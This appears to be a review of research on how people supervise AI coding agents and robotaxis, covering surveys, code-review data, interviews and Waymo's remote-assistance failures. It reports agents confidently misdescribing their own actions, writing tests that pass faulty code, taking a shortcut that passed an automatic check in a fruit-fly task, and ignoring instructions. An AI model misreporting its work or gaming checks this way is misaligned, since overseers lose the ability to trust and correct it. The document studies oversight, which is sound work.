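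### Limits set before the agent starts

Claude Code's users decide how long to leave it running, whereas companies that build agents for particular jobs often decide this in advance. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. From 306 survey responses they selected 86 systems that were in use or being piloted.

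Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68 per cent said their agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. "Intervened" is broader here than in Anthropic's logs because it includes planned points where the agent waits for a person. Ten steps is close to Claude Code's average in Anthropic's June study, where each prompt led to about 10 actions, although some led to more than 100 and an action may not correspond to a step in the survey.

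Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Another investigated faults in live software but could only write reports, leaving engineers to make any changes. Setting such limits is a risk manager's job, and the limits reduce the harm an agent can do even when its supervisor is not paying attention.

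People also do much of the evaluation. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their systems, 74 per cent relied on experts, operators or users to check outputs, and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge. Most of the human checking is output validation, although some takes place before release. Pan and colleagues explain that few of these jobs have a quick automatic test. For example, a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may become apparent only through a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

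Interviewed teams that used a model as a judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Unlike counts of interruptions and objections, these random checks can reveal errors that nobody had reason to suspect.

Only six of the 20 teams trained their models further, and one used reinforcement learning. Teams told Pan and colleagues that further training took a lot of work and often had to be repeated when the underlying model changed. Airbnb and Cursor, which retrain on what people do, are therefore unusual compared with these teams. At most of the interviewed companies, a worker's correction could change an agent only if somebody rewrote its instructions or the documents it used.

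Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through events and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. Engineers may also correctly report that a person checks every fifth step without knowing how careful those checks are. Supervisors' own accounts come from separate interviews and fieldwork.

### Twice as many code changes, with less human review

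Later harm is hard to see in chat logs, but a company's code history at least shows what happened after a session ended. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI.

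Pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after adoption with other developers' output in the same months. They attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, and the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

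Human review did not keep up.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11 ≈ 9). The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so this is only indirect evidence of less attention. Reviewers did engage with much of the AI-written code, which received about 9 per cent more human comments than similar code by the same author and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion.

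Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversal is a narrow measure of harm, because someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it, and developers often patch the fault instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

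Security flaws can take much longer to surface, and code that works today may be very hard to change next year. People who review less code may also find fewer changes to reverse, which would lower the measure. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, but the share does not show this increase because the total number of pull requests rose faster. He and his colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

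The decline in human comments extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review than others, typically by 8 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for these pull requests, and to 46 per cent for those without traceable AI use. AI authorship alone does not explain the decline, since it affected both groups. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

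### Comparing the logs with METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete alone. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer and showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

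In February, Anthropic compared its logs with an earlier METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and Anthropic concluded that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. This does not follow from the two numbers alone, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the software ran. An agent could finish five hours of human work in a 20-minute turn. People who need dependable work also have good reason to delegate less to a model that fails half of its tasks at that length.

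These findings may not hold for newer models. Anthropic's figures on approval and interruption come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Pan and colleagues' survey ended in November 2025. Anthropic used a time horizon of nearly five hours, whereas Baumann and colleagues cite a METR estimate of 12 hours for Claude Code. People who supervise newer models can hand over longer tasks, which leave more to check at the end. If checking takes 10 minutes for each hour the task would take a person, a 12-hour task needs two hours of checking.

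Automatic tests can do some of that checking, but only where someone can define success in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, with its staff's judgement as the test, and that the staff found none of them useful.

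The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times used to calculate the horizons, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

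Time horizons do not measure how much work is left for the supervisor. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that estimating how much AI speeds up research would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. It suggests collecting this data from detailed logs from tools such as Cursor, or from screen recordings.

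## Interviews and fieldwork on how people supervise and coach agents

Researchers have to interview people or watch them work to learn what usage logs leave out. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends watching scientists who program, because their checks may leave no trace in code or chat. Most of the studies described here are about software developers, who did much of their supervising before the agent started and after it finished. Many barely watched while it ran. When they coached an agent, they changed its written instructions and their own habits, but not the model.

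### Four forms of oversight work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for an hour each in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work.

| Form | When | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Before any task | Listing what the agent must never delete | Agents sometimes ignore instructions |
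| Joint planning | Before the agent carries out a task | Drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small parts | Knowing how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Noticing that a run is taking unusually long | Getting the agent back on course |
| Later review | After the agent finishes | Comparing old and new code file by file | Understanding code that somebody else wrote |

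People differed in how much control they set in advance. One engineering manager kept adding to a list of forbidden deletions, while a developer used the default settings. A third person used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had also chosen the model.

Developers planned jointly with agents because agents filled gaps badly on their own. One developer had let an agent work without guidance, and it made an important technical decision in one part of the project, then a conflicting one hours later. Another sometimes wrote the few central lines of code when the agent kept misunderstanding the task in its plan, then let the agent do the rest.

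Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small to need it. On production software, an agent typically finished within about a minute. Intervening also worked poorly. One developer found that an agent did not recover after being redirected, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Some of the interruptions in Anthropic's logs may therefore be abandoned attempts rather than successful corrections.

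The developers talked most about reviewing code after the agent wrote it. One read and approved every line of production code, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent run freely on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the code was unfamiliar, and one developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review everything again after each fix the agent made, since it might have changed something else.

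Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that the division into four partly reflects their questions about what people did before, during and after a run, but they note that developers separated joint planning from monitoring without being asked to.

### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to get through reviews.

Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the work had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from a good plan. Another developer in the same study said that about one time in ten, agents explained their own actions wrongly and with full confidence.

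Developers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. But those tests would have to capture everything the product's designers wanted, and agents often write the tests too. If an agent wrongly applies a shop's 30-day refund limit to damaged goods, it could write code that refuses the refund for a broken lamp, along with a test that passes when the code refuses it.

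As a third shortcut, developers skimmed the names of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. The agent's summary or diagram may leave out the same things that its code does.

People trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10 per cent when they always fail together.

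Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the amount of material developers had to review supports that view. The developers were aiming for "good enough" review, but the researchers did not measure how many errors got through, so we don't know whether they achieved it.

### Right answers from the wrong method in a biology laboratory

Fieldwork outside the software industry gives an example of what such shortcuts can miss. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks.

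In one task, the agent had to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a set of recordings, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the error only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Suppose five flies average 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per second, and the check accepts any answer within 0.5 of the true mean of 10. An agent that measures only the third fly passes. If that fly sits still in the next recording, the same method fails badly. Even when the answer is right, the method discards the variation between flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether the light had a real effect.

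In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher, who knew exactly what to look for, used a quick visual check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines showing their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they do not, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins.

But even this check can miss an error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the code still runs without an error message.

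The leg plot that Passi and Singh present as an example of real-time monitoring is better described as a checkpoint, because the team does not watch the agents continuously and examines their outputs and records after each run. The fieldwork therefore provides little evidence about live supervision outside software.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in a prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. An ordinary user isn't testing the agent, so they don't need to worry about giving away the solution, but writing out the method takes time and is some of the work they wanted to delegate.

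Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Following what agents are doing is hard even on simple tasks. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them all would take about half an hour at 238 words a minute, an average speed for adults.

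The laboratory's staff were evaluating agents as a research project, so they may have had more reason than a busy scientist to examine a passing answer. Their discovery shows that careful review can catch this kind of error, but not how often scientists catch it in everyday work.

### Seven stages of supervising a coding agent

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work and asked them about it. Each developer brought a task from their own projects, worked on it with their usual agents for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised. The seven stages the researchers derived from these sessions correspond roughly to the four forms above.

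| Form in the 2025 interviews | Stages in *The Work Behind Delegation* |
|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Update Assets, at the end of an earlier task |
| Joint planning | Plan |
| Real-time monitoring | Monitor, Wait |
| Later review | Review, Teach, Manual Fix |

A developer plans, hands the task to the agent, and monitors it or waits. When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the result. If something is wrong, they either prompt the agent again (Teach) or correct the code themselves (Manual Fix), then review the result again. Sometimes they also update the instruction files and other lasting resources that agents will use on later tasks.

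The framework changes Sheridan's five functions in three notable ways. Teaching becomes part of planning, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Waiting becomes a separate stage, which one developer used to plan the next task and another sometimes spent watching YouTube. Sheridan's "learn" function, in which the operator learned, becomes updating the files.

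Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit discussion threads from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads, they tagged 1,114 passages. Of these, 33 per cent concerned review, 21 per cent updating assets and 18 per cent planning, compared with 7 per cent each for monitoring and waiting. These shares do not measure how people spend their time, because the researchers chose threads rich in supervisory detail, and people may have more to write about a checking system they built than about waiting. Still, review was also the most discussed form in the 2025 interviews.

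Some people on Reddit had automated much of the checking with hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in an agent's work. One person's hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and sent any failure back to the agent before it could build on the mistake. Others had one agent review another's code, often choosing models from different companies in the hope that they would miss different errors. One relay between two agents stopped and alerted its owner whenever something unusual happened.

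These arrangements may explain why developers still did little monitoring on longer tasks. In 2025 the agent often finished before there was much to watch. By 2026 some developers let agents run for long periods and relied on a detailed plan, automatic checks and a review at the end.

### Supervising several agents with ParallelPilot

Developers with time to spare often start another agent. In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). The interviewees estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding this way, most often with three sessions. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes did not notice that one was waiting for an answer.

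The researchers built ParallelPilot to help with four parts of the work.

1. **Planning.** The developer pastes in a list of tasks, and the software works out which ones depend on each other. If two tasks change the same file, it suggests doing them one after the other.
2. **Teaching.** The software prepares a starting prompt for each agent, and the developer can attach instruction files.
3. **Monitoring.** A dashboard summarises what each agent is doing and refreshes every few seconds.
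4. **Intervening.** An agent's card changes colour when it needs an answer. The developer clicks through to that agent's own window and replies there.

In August 2026, 16 developers tested ParallelPilot. Each worked on two sets of six programming tasks, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per set. The researchers varied the order.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
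|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (own rating, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (own rating, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (own rating, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed tasks 63 per cent faster and reported becoming much better at noticing when an agent needed them. Two other differences were not statistically significant. A test with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, but the contrast with the large gain in noticing is striking. A developer can know that an agent is stuck without knowing what is wrong with its code. Some developers also felt that they knew the work less well once the dashboard kept track of it. One described this as "giving up my internal representation."

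The gain in speed does not account for reviewing and merging code, an important part of the job that the developers did not have to do. The researchers did check that each completed task matched a real change in the code. At the rates in the table, a task took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If reviewing each result took another five minutes, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain in speed would shrink to about 20 per cent.

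Some of the benefit may also have come from the five-minute training video about the approach that developers watched before using ParallelPilot. Of the eight who used the tool first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file. This probably made the measured difference smaller than it would have been if separate groups had worked with and without the tool.

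### Where the comparison with managing people breaks down

Six people across the two ParallelPilot studies compared their work to managing staff. An engineering manager asked agents for the kind of update junior colleagues give in a daily meeting, to check both their progress and whether their approach was sensible. Habits like this may well carry over from managing people to supervising agents.

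Long and colleagues point out that managing people also involves relationships, mutual accountability and professional development, and they leave open how much of this applies to agents. The other studies suggest differences in memory and accountability. A junior colleague who is told that damaged goods are exempt from the returns limit will usually remember it the next day, but a coding agent may start its next session without that information unless somebody has written it down. A colleague can also be held accountable for a mistake, but an agent can't, so all the responsibility stays with people.

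One developer compared using ParallelPilot to being promoted from engineer to manager, with more attention to goals and less to details. An engineering manager's staff still understand the code, but if agents wrote all of it and the developer only followed their progress, there may be nobody who understands it.

### What interviews with a few experts can establish

If several developers independently describe a practice in detail, it probably exists. Interviews can also reveal reasons that logs miss, such as when a developer restarts an agent because redirecting it does not work. But interviews are poor evidence of how common a practice is or how well it works.

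These studies can miss practices altogether. Park and colleagues stopped recruiting when new sessions no longer added stages to their framework. If they had drawn their 19 developers at random, they would have had about a 1 per cent chance of missing a practice that one developer in five uses (0.8¹⁹), and a 38 per cent chance of missing one that one in 20 uses (0.95¹⁹). Rare practices may matter a great deal if they prevent or cause serious accidents.

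None of the studies used a random sample. Dhanorkar and colleagues began with professional contacts, and Long and colleagues recruited within Microsoft. Experienced users at a rich company are a good source of methods that work, but they have generous budgets and early access to tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble. That seems likely, though beginners may also supervise differently. In Anthropic's logs, for example, beginners approved each action.

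The studies also agree partly because they share people and ideas. Samir Passi co-wrote both the developer interviews and the laboratory report, which use similar categories. Park and colleagues showed their participants Sheridan's framework before asking them to draw their own, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the diagrams.

Unflattering self-reports, such as a developer's admission that they barely read an agent's code, are more believable than flattering ones because people have less reason to exaggerate them. Interviewers for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tried to make such admissions easier. They told 12 people that there were no right or wrong answers, described how users sometimes carry on with little checking, and asked whether this sounded familiar. This wording reduces embarrassment but suggests an answer. Participants also cannot report errors they never noticed, however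 honest they are.

Watching people work avoids some of these problems, but it can change how they behave. The developers Park and colleagues observed were sharing their screens and explaining themselves aloud, so they may have paid more attention than usual.

### Sorting the practices by role

Some of the practices fit the roles of supervisor, coach and risk manager easily, and others do not.

| Practice | Closest role | Fit |
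|---|---|---|
| Listing what an agent must never delete | Risk manager | Good |
| Agreeing a plan, or stopping a run that has gone wrong | Supervisor | Good |
| Adding a repeated mistake to an instruction file | Coach | Good |
| Sending a correction after review | Supervisor and coach | Partial, since the lesson may last only for that session |
| Writing a hook | Coach and risk manager | Partial, since it changes later behaviour by enforcing a check |
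| Having one agent review another | Risk manager | Partial, since the person designs the check but does not carry it out |
| Reading finished code | None | Poor, since this is output validation |
| Fixing code by hand after a run | None | Poor, since this is ordinary programming |
| Waiting | None | Poor, though deciding that it is safe to wait is managing risk |

Reading finished code, the work people discussed most, fits least well among roles beyond reviewing outputs. It is still output validation, even when an agent wrote the code and also ran commands and tests. At least in software, the newer roles have therefore added to the older work without replacing it.

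Risk management is also divided between people. Individual developers decide what their agents may delete, while another team may choose the agent and its model. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 448 Microsoft developers described where they did and did not want AI involved over the next few years. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were less willing to let it act on tasks they felt accountable for, and more willing to let it make decisions on mentally demanding ones. Letting AI make those decisions could be risky, since a decision that is hard to make may also be hard to check.

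That sample is much larger than those in the interview studies, but only 1,193 of the 8,000 people Choudhuri and colleagues invited responded. The researchers discarded 412 of those responses because the written answers had too little content, and others for different reasons. The answers also describe preferences, and a developer with a deadline may allow an agent more freedom than they would endorse in a survey.

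### What coaching changes

People in these studies coach agents mostly by editing text. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads one called AGENTS.md. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), both programs insert the file's contents into a message to the model. As with the support worker's notes, the model's weights stay the same.

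A vendor might separately train a model on developers' corrections, as Cursor does with users' reactions. The interview and observation studies did not trace what happened to such data. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one developer said they did not know what happened to the data they sent to the models, so people may be coaching a model without knowing it.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned written instructions into programs that could check agents' work, and applied them to code changes from 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. An average can hide this split. If an instruction file has ten rules that apply equally often, 70 per cent compliance may mean that the agent always follows seven and ignores three. Repeating those three more forcefully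 may achieve less than writing hooks to enforce them.

Agents can also become less likely to follow instructions during a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a deliberately trivial rule tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. The study recommends hooks that repeat a rule partway through and automatic checks at the end. Compliance may fall at a different rate for rules that require several steps or some judgement.

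Agents that follow written instructions may not do better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents followed the instructions in context files well, but that the files did not generally help them complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20 per cent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex and found no measurable effect on correctness, though it could not rule out an effect of up to roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed mainly because they implemented features badly, and information about the project did not fix that. Context files therefore seem better suited to teaching local conventions, such as which testing tool to use, than to improving an agent's skill.

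A coach also has to remove outdated lessons. For example, an instruction file may tell the agent to report progress with a command that the project has since replaced. The agent receives this file at the start but sees the current code only when it opens the relevant files, so it may follow the old rule. One Reddit user had the agent record every error in a file called MISTAKES.md. If nobody prunes such a file, it could fill up with advice about code that no longer exists.

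Developers who coach agents also learn which tasks the agents handle reliably and how much detail they need. One person on Reddit read the agent's reasoning partly to write better prompts next time. *The Work Behind Delegation* emphasises the instruction files, but the developers' own learning is the kind Sheridan had in mind. A developer's sense of what an agent gets wrong is harder to pass on to a colleague than an instruction file, and it may no longer apply when the vendor replaces the model.

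## Company disclosures about remote staff behind robotaxis and shop robots

The developers who tested ParallelPilot ran about three AI agents at once, but some companies now pay people to help dozens of machines each. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. In Manila, about 60 people look after robots that restock shelves in Japanese shops. The companies have disclosed these staff numbers, but the robotaxi companies won't say how often their vehicles need help. Accident investigators and city officials have documented two failures at Waymo, one caused partly by a remote assistant's wrong answer and the other by a shortage of assistants.

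### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the process to phoning a friend. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes it in more detail.

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Software matches the request with a free assistant who has passed the test for that type of question.
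3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. Some requests only involve checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the answer with current conditions and decides whether to use it.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

Remote staff answer a Waymo car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps control throughout, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

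These assistants do less than Sheridan's supervisor. They don't set the car's goal or watch it drive, and they get involved only when the car's software requests help. The arrangement therefore offers little protection when the software is wrong but assigns high confidence to its choice, because such an error is unlikely to trigger a request.

Waymo's most experienced assistants form a separate Event Response Team for emergencies, based entirely in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. They can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation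 Safety Board (NTSB).

### What 70 people for 3,000 cars means

The figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) work out to about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo Reveals Key Stat*, called the number of assistants surprisingly small and important for Waymo's commercial prospects.

The ratio does not show how busy the assistants are. If each car makes *r* requests an hour that need a person, and each takes *t* seconds, an assistant is busy for this share of the time:

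43 × *r* × *t* / 3,600.

If each car makes one 20-second request per hour, the share is 24 per cent. If the request takes 80 seconds, the share is about 95 per cent, and a small rise in demand would create a queue.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people. Together, Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles every hour. Seventy people working without a pause could answer 12,600 requests an hour at 20 seconds each, or one for every two miles driven. At two minutes each, they could answer one for every 11 miles. Waymo's figures therefore rule out a hidden driver for every car, but the cars could need help every few miles or hardly ever.

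The figure of 70 counts the people on duty at one time, so the total workforce is larger. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. Waymo also employs mechanics, depot staff and others whom the figure leaves out, which makes it difficult to compare companies. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers for every car at Cruise. Taken at face value, that is about 65 times as many workers per car as at Waymo, but the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

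Waymo's letter treats "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, although it gives the number of assistants and the size of the fleet. The confidential ratios are presumably more detailed, perhaps by city or time of day, and would better show whether enough people are available when cars need them. The published figures may also be out of date. Waymo operated in six US cities in February and in 15 by August, where its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

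### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

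The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the cause. But the sequence of events suggests a weakness in the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. The car had stopped correctly, and the human answer made the outcome worse. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a query it sent because its software was uncertain.

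Markey's office cites the case in its 2026 industry report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. A misread image or a hurried answer seems at least as likely, and Waymo judges assistants on both correctness and handling time.

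The incident is also relevant to a dispute over whether remote staff are drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, argues that the car weighs their advice as coming from a trusted source and remains responsible for what it does. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. One word from Michigan was apparently enough to make the car pass the bus, though nobody there steered it.

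### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

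The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a fuller account of the damage in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

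A ratio of assistants to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need help for the same reason. If 1,500 cars sent a request at once and all 70 assistants were free to answer, the last car would wait nearly 11 minutes at 30 seconds per request, or about 43 minutes at two minutes per request. It might then have to ask again at the next junction. The real staffing that day could have been different, and other cities would have needed assistants too.

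Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a jam either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. A system that treats each car separately would struggle to work out that order. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage for operational problems, which resembles the priority scores in Fleet-DAgger.

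Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right about the backlog, though the software's design contributed by having so many cars request confirmation. Waymo had added these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue but also give people fewer chances to correct the cars.

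### Seven companies' answers to Senator Markey

Markey sent the same 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026 and published their answers at the end of March. Aurora runs driverless lorries, and the others run or test passenger vehicles. The table combines the companies' letters with details his staff obtained later.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can staff move the vehicle themselves? |
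|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to staff, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Only by prompting a 2 mph creep |
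| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 | No |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on American road rules. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and says no other company uses overseas staff. The concern about road rules is reasonable, but the companies published no error rates by location, so the letters do not show whether overseas assistants make more mistakes.

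The report also emphasises connection delay, or latency. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. If an assistant takes five seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second in each direction adds only 4 per cent. Delay matters much more at Tesla, whose staff can take direct control as a last resort once the car has stopped. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla says it checks the connection quality before staff take control, but it did not disclose the delay.

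Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains new staff for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months.

None of the seven companies would say how often its remote staff help. Waymo calls the number of requests a trade secret and says it is not material to judging the system. It also says the rate per mile has fallen "materially", which outsiders cannot check without the number. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. These shares do not show whether remote help became more or less frequent. For example, if there were 100 interactions in 2022, about 10 were about something else. Motional's 2026 figure would fit a total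 of about 11 if those other interactions stayed at 10, or about 106 if they rose to 100.

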